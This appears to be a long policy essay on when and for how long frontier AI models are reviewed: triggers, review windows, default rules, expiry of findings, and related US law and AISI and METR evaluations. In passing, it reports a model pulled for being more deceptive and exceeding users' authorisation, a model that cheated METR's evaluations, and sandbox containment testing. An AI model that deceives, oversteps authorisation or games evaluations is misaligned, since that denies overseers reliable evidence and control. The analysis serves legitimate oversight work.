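| RAISE Act, incident report | The developer determines that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, training compute triggers notification. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" when its training compute reaches 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Because a developer plans its computing budget in advance, it may have to notify the European Commission before training begins. That gives the Commission time to prepare, but it learns only that a large model is coming. The evidence about the model's capabilities arrives months later, in the Model Report.

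Neither the Code nor SB 53 guarantees outside reviewers time to examine that evidence before a model's release, or provides for a review that could change the release. A developer can publish its SB 53 report on the day it releases the model, and the Code allows the full report to arrive three weeks after release. These rules create a record that regulators can use afterwards, and they may discourage developers from making claims they cannot defend.

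In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the Californian law, Ziosi (2026) presents this as a deliberate response to the evidence dilemma. SB 53 first collects evidence from companies and lets government bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. This approach is a defensible way to learn about the industry as a whole, but it offers little protection against the first seriously dangerous model a company releases.

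SB 53 also applies to models that the company has not released. Every three months, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can propose a different schedule and chooses how to assess the risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. These fines have less force against a company whose framework makes few commitments.

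After release, it is hard to decide which changes are large enough to need another review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. Under it, OpenAI updates its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. Further post-training, a serious incident or a new use of the model inside OpenAI's systems might undermine that case. The company may also run quicker, lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed.

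OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The exception for unchanged capabilities is the most doubtful because new agent methods can make an old model more capable even if OpenAI changes nothing. OpenAI accepts elsewhere in the same document that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. An old claim that a model lacks a capability may therefore need to be reviewed again, even if the developer thinks the model is the same.

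The exception for an upcoming release depends on a plan that may change. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded what users had authorised. If a company skips an update because a new model is three weeks away, and then cancels that model, the skipped update should become due immediately.

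Reviews triggered by release leave a larger gap, because a company may use a model internally before launch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and improved its monitoring before restoring access to a limited group.

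OpenAI presents this as support for releasing models gradually, which seems right. It also shows why the first review should come before the first release. If staff had not used the model, a reviewer working from the old tests would have missed these failures. But those staff were exposed to the model's behavior before any trigger based on public release would have prompted a review.

### Training: making the case before a run continues

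A training trigger deals with this problem by requiring a review before the developer creates a more capable model. The simplest version depends on a threshold, like the Critical level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which applies even during development. But someone first has to discover that the model has reached the threshold.

In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, even if the developer has found no danger.

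OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a safety case, but calls that standard an "aspirational north star". It thinks AI models will be harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants because unexpected behaviour can appear at each new level of capability.

The procedure has several steps, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The team responsible for a run writes the case. It has to cover how training will avoid teaching the model bad behaviour, how the company will contain the model and how it will monitor it.
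2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. The company also prepares a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

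The last step is the most useful part of the proposal, because a review before the run can go out of date within days, but an unanswered alert stops the run even if the reviewers didn't foresee the problem. The dissent report is also a good idea, since people who have spent months preparing a run are unlikely to look as hard for reasons to cancel it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deploying a system. This description does not fit a training run well, because the resulting model does not exist yet. If a developer argues that its model will still be unable to take over a company network after another month of reinforcement learning, it is making a forecast. A reviewer has no more reason to accept this forecast than any other forecast of a dangerous capability.

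The reviewer can judge the claims about safeguards, though. Before the run starts, testers can try to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model trains. They can also raise a false alert at three in the morning and see whether anybody responds. In its safety case, the company should therefore argue that it could contain the model even if the model became much more capable than expected. A case that depends mainly on the model remaining weak is not ready for a finding at this stage.

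By November 2026, OpenAI had extended the idea beyond training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in closed environments, use by employees for practical work, and wider release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Reviewers consider both the model and its safeguards, because the safeguards' role changes at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Once employees or customers use the model, safety depends more on how it behaves and on controls in the surrounding system.

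The main weakness is that OpenAI still does most of this reviewing itself. The chief scientist can veto a run but may also want its results. Outside auditors would have enough access to check a safety case under the September guidelines, and evaluators embedded in the company could look at it earlier, but nobody outside OpenAI has a veto. Thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carried it out in full.

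Competition could also weaken the procedure. OpenAI says that its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, which it says was not prompted by any safety incident. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could sensibly make it an early task to agree on which runs need a safety case and how much training one case covers. Without a common rule, a company could approve one very long run in January and treat the rest of the year's training as a continuation.

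### Matching the trigger to the claim

A claim that a model has some ability is ready for review as soon as somebody can repeat the demonstration, so that should trigger the review. If the developer's engineers find in March that a checkpoint can break into a guarded network, the developer has no reason to delay review until the next Risk Report or the model's release. With reviews every six months, an ability that appeared at a random time would go unreviewed for three months on average, and staff might be using the model throughout.

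Compute and training triggers still help because they prompt testing, which may reveal an ability nobody had suspected, after a fourfold increase in compute or just before reinforcement learning starts. Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models comes close to a trigger based on discovery, but the start of the 30 days would be harder to delay if it depended on the first repeatable result instead of the company's own determination.

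An inability claim needs a different trigger. More training or better tools could overturn it, so a formal finding made at an arbitrary point in training would be out of date almost immediately. A finding is most useful when the developer has settled on a version and is about to give more people access to it. This happens both at first use by staff and at public release, and OpenAI's reviews between stages cover both. Afterwards, it is useful to set a date by which somebody must check the claim again, even if nothing obvious has changed.

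The developer with the June launch would then face two reviews of what its model cannot do. In May, before employees get the model, reviewers would assess whether it is safe for a few thousand known people on monitored machines, and in June whether it is safe for anyone with an account. If the company cancels the launch and keeps the model for its own researchers, the May review will already have covered that use.

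## How long reviewers get, and what happens when time runs out

A trigger makes a review due, but the review window determines how much time the reviewer has. The window runs from the day the reviewer gets access to the model until its planned release. If it closes before the reviewer reaches a finding, a default rule determines whether the developer may release the model anyway. In 2026 the US government set a window without a default rule, while companies and think tanks proposed default rules that contradict one another.

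### The 30-day request

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for examining the strongest models before release. The system covers cyber capabilities only. A developer that takes part goes through four steps:

1. While the model is still under development, the developer asks the government whether it is a "covered frontier model".
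2. Agencies measure the model's cyber capabilities with a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is above the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

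"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could comply with the order by giving access for only a few days. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the wait for public release can be longer than 30 days, because the period ends when partners get the model. The order has no rule for what happens if the agencies are still testing on day 30, so it doesn't oblige the developer to wait.

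An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. Mondaq's legal analysis *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version and describes it as a compromise between officials concerned about national security and those opposed to regulation. The Next Web reports that the draft would also have made the review mandatory, and that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared the order would weaken America's lead in AI.

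The final order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. However, the order does not affect the government's powers under other laws, and the government used one of those powers ten days later.

### Requests that are hard to refuse

On 12 June the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5, which in effect suspended access to it worldwide. Sexton (2026) explains in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government eventually lifted the restrictions but did not explain why or say what had made the model safe.

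Sexton contrasts this with the treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he says had similar capabilities and faced no such order. He cites a coding comparison, which is weak evidence that the two models were equally dangerous. His complaint about procedure is stronger, because other testers can try to reproduce a way around a model's safeguards within hours. Officials could therefore have reached a quick finding and published their reasons.

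Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI said it would comply.

According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a White House official insisted that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that taking part is voluntary. That accurately describes the order, but OpenAI had a strong reason to treat a request as an instruction because Anthropic had just spent weeks negotiating to get its models back on the market. Companies in that position have the burdens of a licensing system without its usual protections, such as a published standard, a deadline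 and a right of appeal.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, roughly on schedule. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the date testing would start. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

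The government has good reason to keep the tests secret. Developers could train their models on published tests, which would make the scores meaningless, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But publishing how many days the NSA gets, and what happens on day 31, would not help anyone hack a network. Unless the government publishes those rules, an outsider who sees a company release a model cannot tell whether the model passed, whether it failed, or whether the time for review ran out first. The threshold for counting as a covered frontier model is also secret, so if a company announces that its model is not covered, outsiders cannot check the claim.

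Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsors an AI oversight bill, argued that this work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026). Nolan's Fortune article also reports a concern that Washington may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

The reported plan to exempt open models from review is particularly hard to defend. Officials told companies that they planned to review only closed models, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, a digest of a press report with anonymous sources. A company can switch off a closed model, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, if a reviewer finds a danger after release. Nobody can recall an open model, so it needs a review before release more than an equally capable closed one does. Officials may have reasoned that the most capable models are closed,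 which would justify testing fewer open models but not exempting them all.

The White House does not appear to have published the framework by December 2026. By then it was working publicly on a separate voluntary accord, which six companies had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines they agreed on 3 December. The companies are to hire auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls and hold a meeting of an independent board committee. None of these deadlines sets how many days a government reviewer gets with a model. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force might propose a number, since its 120-day report is to cover standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

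### Competing default rules

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress first make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, permanent and fund it properly. Once the center had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. The center would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the center's findings and its own response.

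Congress would also set a time limit, though OpenAI does not suggest a number of days. If the center missed the deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or anything else, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the plan's title, Khan (2026) argues that such a gate is only as strong as the center's capacity, because more models are released without a finding when the center is overloaded. Khan accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers. But under this plan, the only protections left after a bad finding are publicity and later liability, which cannot undo a catastrophe.

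This criticism is right about capacity, but the deadline matters less in OpenAI's plan than it first appears. Even a review completed on time could not stop a release, so if the center misses the deadline, the public loses only a report. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to refuse any advanced model that has not had a recognised safety evaluation. Under that rule, a developer that released its model after a missed deadline could not sell it to the government, so it would have a commercial reason to let the center finish.

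Eight days later, Anthropic proposed something much stricter. Khan describes it as a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block a deployment that failed or reverse one that had already happened. If time runs out, a reviewer with the power to reverse a deployment can let the launch go ahead, continue testing, and withdraw the model if the results are bad. This works only if the model runs on the company's own computers, so a law on this pattern would need a stricter default for models with published weights.

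Sexton's proposal for Third Way would also make review mandatory, and a model that failed could not be released. The reviewer could be CAISI or a private auditor licensed by the government, known as an independent verification organisation. He expects CAISI to be slower and more exposed to political interference, while the auditors would be paid by the companies they judge and would find it harder to use classified information.

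Sexton wants decisions to be "time-bound and reversible" but does not say how long they should last. He could mean that a decision to block a model expires after, say, 60 days unless somebody renews it, so the model is released by default. He could also mean that the reviewer has 60 days to decide and the developer cannot release the model without approval, so a late reviewer keeps it off the market. He wants a judgement before every launch, which fits the second reading better.

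Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June and introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Both rely on the same kind of private auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But neither text would create a review window, because, as Sexton points out, neither requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it.

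| Proposal | Can the government stop a release? | What if there is no finding by launch day? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Not under the order itself | Nothing obliges the developer to wait |
| OpenAI's plan | No | The developer may release the model without penalty |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | The government could still reverse the release later |
| Third Way's proposal | Yes, if the model fails its review | Unclear, but the developer would probably have to wait |
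| FRONTIER Act | Yes, by emergency order | The release goes ahead |

### Release, wait or extend

As a compromise, Khan suggests giving the reviewer a time-limited extension after a missed deadline, instead of releasing the model automatically. Whether an extension is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely the model is to be dangerous.

The invented numbers from the earlier comparison of early and late review can illustrate this. Releasing a dangerous model is a loss of 100, and a false alarm about a safe one is a loss of 5. A completed review catches 90% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. Let p be the chance that this model is dangerous and D the loss from the extra delay.

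Automatic release has an expected loss of 100p. An extension lets through a tenth of dangerous models, which costs 10p, and adds 0.5(1 − p) for false alarms, plus D. The extension is therefore better if:

D < 90.5p − 0.5

If one model in ten is dangerous, an extension is worthwhile as long as the loss from the delay is less than 8.55. If only one in a hundred is, the limit falls to about 0.4, and it would usually be better to release the model. Both limits assume that the reviewer will finish in the extra time. If the chance of finishing is only 50%, the extension is worth half as much, and the first limit drops to about 4.3.

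This suggests that the default rule should depend on what the reviewer has found so far. Suppose the developer with the June launch gives an institute access in May. If the model gets much further into a simulated network than any previous model in the first week of tests, p has risen and the institute should get more time. If the institute never started testing because its staff were busy, it has no new reason for suspicion, and a long delay is harder to justify. The law could require a written reason and a list of the remaining tests, to stop reviewers from claiming an extension every time.

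Each default also affects how people behave before the deadline. If a model is released automatically on day 30, the developer gains by being slow to answer questions or repair a broken connection. Starting the clock only when the reviewer has working access, and stopping it whenever the developer causes a delay, would help. If a model can't be released until the reviewer is satisfied, the reviewer has little reason to hurry, and a government that dislikes a company can harm it by leaving the review unfinished.

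No default rule works well if the reviewer is usually late. Sexton puts the center's budget at $15 million a year, more than the $10 million the Associated Press reported, but he considers even that too little for systematic testing. The draft Great American AI Act implied about $100 million. Khan expects expert staff and secure computers would still be harder to get than ordinary computing power.

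Average capacity can also be misleading, because launches cluster. Suppose five companies each release four major models a year, and the center has two teams that each take a month per review. The center can do 24 reviews a year and needs to do only 20. But if three companies launch in the same month, one model gets no review, and under automatic release its developer releases it anyway. Such months are quite likely when companies watch one another's launch dates.

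### What 30 days is enough for

Evidence can take days or months to collect, so no single review period suits every capability claim. For cyberattacks, the speed of testing often depends mainly on how many computers are available. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts, testers need about 300 independent attempts that all fail. If each attempt takes five hours, roughly the time GPT-6.2 Astra took to complete AISI's hardest simulated attack, one copy of the model would need 62 days to make 300 attempts, and twenty copies running at once would need just over three days.

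Testers still have to build the networks, improve the prompts and read the records, but they can prepare much of this before they get the model. Cheating of the kind METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol can also make a quick result useless. Even so, thirty days is a reasonable time for a well-prepared team to test a cyber claim, and the order covers only cyber claims. The cut from 90 days therefore does less damage than it would in a general review of dangerous capabilities.

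Thirty days is too short for a laboratory trial with people. Between June and August 2025, researchers ran a randomised trial of whether AI models helped 153 novices with a sequence of biology tasks. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The researchers published the results in February 2026, at least five months after the trial ended. By then, developers had released stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

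Even after all that time, the trial left a good deal of doubt about the models' effect. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better, and a six-point gain would have nearly doubled the completion rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had.

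The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about a small number of unusually able novices, who may be the people a reviewer most needs to worry about. A larger trial would not necessarily take longer, since more people can work at the same time, but researchers would still have to wait for cells to grow and for participants to repeat failed steps.

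A 90-day window might just have been long enough for the laboratory work, but not for the recruitment before it or the analysis after it. Extending the window to fit such a trial would delay every model by most of a year, which nobody proposes. Running trials continuously on models already in use would be more practical. Reviewers could then spend the 30 days testing whether a new model is similar enough to those models for the old results to apply. If it is much better at guiding practical work, they should report that there is no good evidence for an inability claim, and the developer should add safeguards on the assumption that the model can help.

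A long window is also of little use without the right access. A reviewer who can only chat with the finished product for 30 days may learn less than one who has ten days to test the model with its safeguards off and can see its reasoning and the developer's test records. The first reviewer will spend much of the month finding ways past refusals, and may still not know whether the model lacks a capability or is refusing to use it. Executive Order 14409 requires protections for the developer's secrets but does not specify what access the government gets. A useful rule would set a minimum for both the length of the window and the level of access. The window should also start when reviewers get a version close to the one the company will release.

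### Why a judge may have to be involved

An American law that let officials hold back a model would probably face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is the leading case on the timing of such decisions. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure gave too little protection against unjustified censorship. The Court held that a censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, specified period. The censor must then prove that the law does not protect the film, and the judge must decide promptly.

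The Court has since relaxed these requirements for some licences. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), on licences for sexually oriented businesses, the lead opinion required a time limit and prompt access to a court but did not require the city to start the court case. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not apply the film rules to permits for large events in parks, because the permits did not depend on what people planned to say. Officials still needed standards clear enough for a court to check their decisions.

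Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. The closest precedents are about encryption software in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, but the president could then take as long as he liked, and applicants had no meaningful review in court. The appeals court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

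Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, which programmers read to learn how a program works. Nobody can read billions of numbers that way. The government could also argue that it is regulating what a model does, such as breaking into a network, rather than any idea its developer wants to express. But chatbots produce text, so a judge might see a rule about which chatbots people may use as a rule about what they may read. Legislators would be unwise to count on either argument winning.

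If the strict rules do apply, the agency could not hold a model indefinitely while it looks for staff. But the rules fit rather well with Khan's time-limited extension. The reviewer would have a fixed window, and could keep the model off the market after that only by persuading a judge that the evidence justified more time. The judge would need to consider only whether the remaining tests could change the assessment of the model's danger and what would happen if the company released it first, without settling whether the model was dangerous. American judges already consider similar questions of fitness and hardship.

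OpenAI's plan largely avoids the constitutional problem because its reviewer cannot block anything, but the plans from Anthropic and Third Way don't avoid it. A secret threshold would be even harder to defend, because a company that has never seen the threshold can hardly argue in court that its model falls below it.

A system may be subject to these rules even if it is called voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission told distributors which books it found objectionable, often reminding them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban books. A request to limit a launch, made weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's model, somewhat resembles this, although officials would reply that they acted to protect national security and that OpenAI agreed.

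### Testing first in Washington or in London

When two governments want to test the same model, the order of testing can determine how much time each gets. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relays the report, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

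It is less clear how the request affected AISI. Its director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee that AISI had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 but had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Both facts are consistent with a US-first policy, since American agencies could have finished testing Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release too. Anthropic said AISI had no access because Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Mint takes this as a sign that the company was following the request, but it could also describe an ordinary limited release.

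On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had quickly reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The American reasoning had some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in software that US hospitals and banks use, each additional copy or test report is another thing to steal, so it makes sense to begin repairs before sharing the model. But testing in sequence leaves the second reviewer less time. Suppose a developer has a finished model on 1 May and plans to launch on 15 June. If US agencies take their full 30 days first, AISI gets 15, and an institute that needs three weeks would have to ask for a later launch or give up part of its work. If both start on 1 May, each has 45 days.

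Losing AISI as a reviewer would be a serious setback, since it is far better funded than its American counterpart and would bring a second team with different tools. The two governments could keep most of the security benefit by giving US agencies a much shorter head start. The agencies might have the model alone for the first week, report any urgent flaws to the companies that need to fix them, and then test alongside AISI for the remaining 38 days.

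## How long a finding stays valid

A reviewer who finishes in time has judged one version of a model, with certain tools and a limited amount of computing time. The finding is valid while those conditions hold, or while any changes are too small to alter the answer. Several kinds of change can end it:

- The developer trains the model further and produces a new checkpoint.
- Users give the model more tools or more test-time computation, which is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. AISI usually allows 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task when it measures time horizons for cyber work. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. Without it, the same model solved the sixth on every attempt.
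- Somebody finds a better way to elicit what the model can do. In 2023 the evaluators who later became METR needed to test the final version of GPT-4, and fine-tune it themselves, before they could judge its risky capabilities reliably, according to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.
- The developer gives more people access. The model may be no more capable, but a finding about a few hundred monitored employees does not cover the public.
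- Someone discovers an error in the measurement.

Most of these changes are a greater threat to inability findings than to ability findings.

| Change | Finding that the model can do something dangerous | Finding that it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Still true of the old version, and a sensible assumption about the new one | Ends |
| More tools or computation | Stands | Ends beyond the tools and budget tested |
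| Better elicitation | Stands | Ends if the new method might plausibly bring success |
| Wider access | Stands, but the safeguards need another review | Stands if testers had at least the skill and resources of the new users |
| Measurement error | May fall | May fall |

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the earlier version was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer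 checkpoint had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was twice as good as the first version. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7% to 65% for the first version and from 26% to 88% for the newer one.

Fisher's exact test compares the two versions, which together succeeded nine times in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes instead of six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

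This does not show that the versions were equally good either. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment with ten attempts per version would give a statistically significant result only about 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an experiment would need 40 to 50 attempts per version. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so each version might use four or five billion tokens.

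AISI also had evidence from "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack focused on industrial control systems. The first version could not complete it, but the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first version also had ten attempts, an exact test combining both simulations gives about a 7% probability that a difference this large would arise by chance. The newer checkpoint was therefore probably stronger, but these results don't show by how much.

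For some purposes the exact size of the difference does not matter. Three successes in April had already shown that the model could complete The Last Ones, so a reviewer did not need the May results to reach an ability finding. But anyone who had concluded in April that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower had to abandon that conclusion in May. AISI had pointed out that in the April failure the model got stuck on ordinary computer systems before the industrial ones, so the result did not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks. It also expected better results from a larger token budget.

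The success rate would matter more if a capability threshold required reliable attacks. An attacker with five independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success if the true success rate is 30%, and a 99% chance if it is 60%. Both are high enough to worry a defender. The difference between 30% and 60% matters much more if the attacker gets only one attempt before someone notices. AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they do not show which situation is more realistic.

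### When the model stays the same

A finding can also change because its author corrects a calculation. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting this curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the original calculation included a penalty on large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, making the estimated horizon too long. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, though the models had not changed.

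Suppose a company's policy requires extra security once a model reaches a time horizon of ten hours. A 20% downward correction would reverse the finding for a model estimated at 11 hours, by lowering the estimate to 8.8, but not for one estimated at 20 hours, which would fall only to 16. METR's correction made recent models look less capable, but a future error could make a model appear to be below the threshold when it is above it.

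METR then checked how much other reasonable choices would change its estimates, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was just under 12 hours. Removing the publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours and 11 minutes. In a separate check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved its recorded performance, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours because the fitted curve became steeper. The horizon for 80% success almost doubled, to more than two hours.

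The task lengths are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. METR thinks correcting for errors in task lengths could lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

The measurements can still be useful. METR found that reasonable alternatives generally stayed within the published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in each direction. A reviewer who reports "probably between 6 and 24 hours" will rarely have to withdraw the finding because of a correction like this one, but a reviewer who reports "12 hours" and compares it with a threshold of ten may well have to. METR's later figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were even more fragile. Reviewers who keep the records of every attempt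 can correct a calculation without asking the company for access again.

### Expiry dates and duties to reopen

The simplest way to keep a finding current is to give it an expiry date. A reviewer could base the date on how far the model was below the threshold and how fast models are improving:

months until expiry = doubling time × log₂(margin)

If a model can complete tasks a quarter as long as the threshold, the margin is 4. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, the finding would last 9.4 months. With a margin of 1.5, it would last under three months.

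This is only a rough guide, because AISI's doubling time describes the best models available at each date. A model that nobody retrains will probably improve more slowly, through better tools and prompts, while a new checkpoint may improve suddenly. If the April finding about Cooling Tower had been valid for six months, it would have stood until October, even though the newer checkpoint had overturned it by May.

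If findings expire, someone also has to be available to renew them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may lack the capacity to measure a model until some time after its release, or at all. If a finding expires before anyone can renew it, the safest default is for the developer to apply the safeguards required for a model that has crossed the threshold. That would give the developer a good reason to book the next review early.

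Under a duty to reopen, the developer must tell the reviewer about any material change, and the reviewer decides whether the old finding still holds. This would have caught the newer Mythos checkpoint immediately. But the developer knows about most changes first and has an interest in calling them minor. Companies already judge whether a change is material when they decide whether to update a model report.

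It would be better to settle what counts as material before anyone knows the result. For the developer with the June launch, the finding might end with:

> This finding covers the checkpoint saved on 20 May, with up to 100 million tokens per task and the tools listed above. It expires on 20 November. It reopens earlier if the company trains the model further, raises the token limit, adds a tool for finding or exploiting software flaws, or publishes the weights.

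A developer might offer a quick retest to show that a change was harmless. The Mythos results show why this is unreliable, since two sets of ten attempts would usually fail to detect a doubling of the success rate from 30% to 60%.

Someone also has to be able to act on a reopened finding. The law that Anthropic proposed in June would let the government reverse a release. Without that power, a reviewer who overturns a finding after release can only inform the company and the public.

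### Evaluators inside the company

Outside reviewers depend on the company to report changes. Another approach is to give evaluators enough access to see changes themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models and the processes used to train them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

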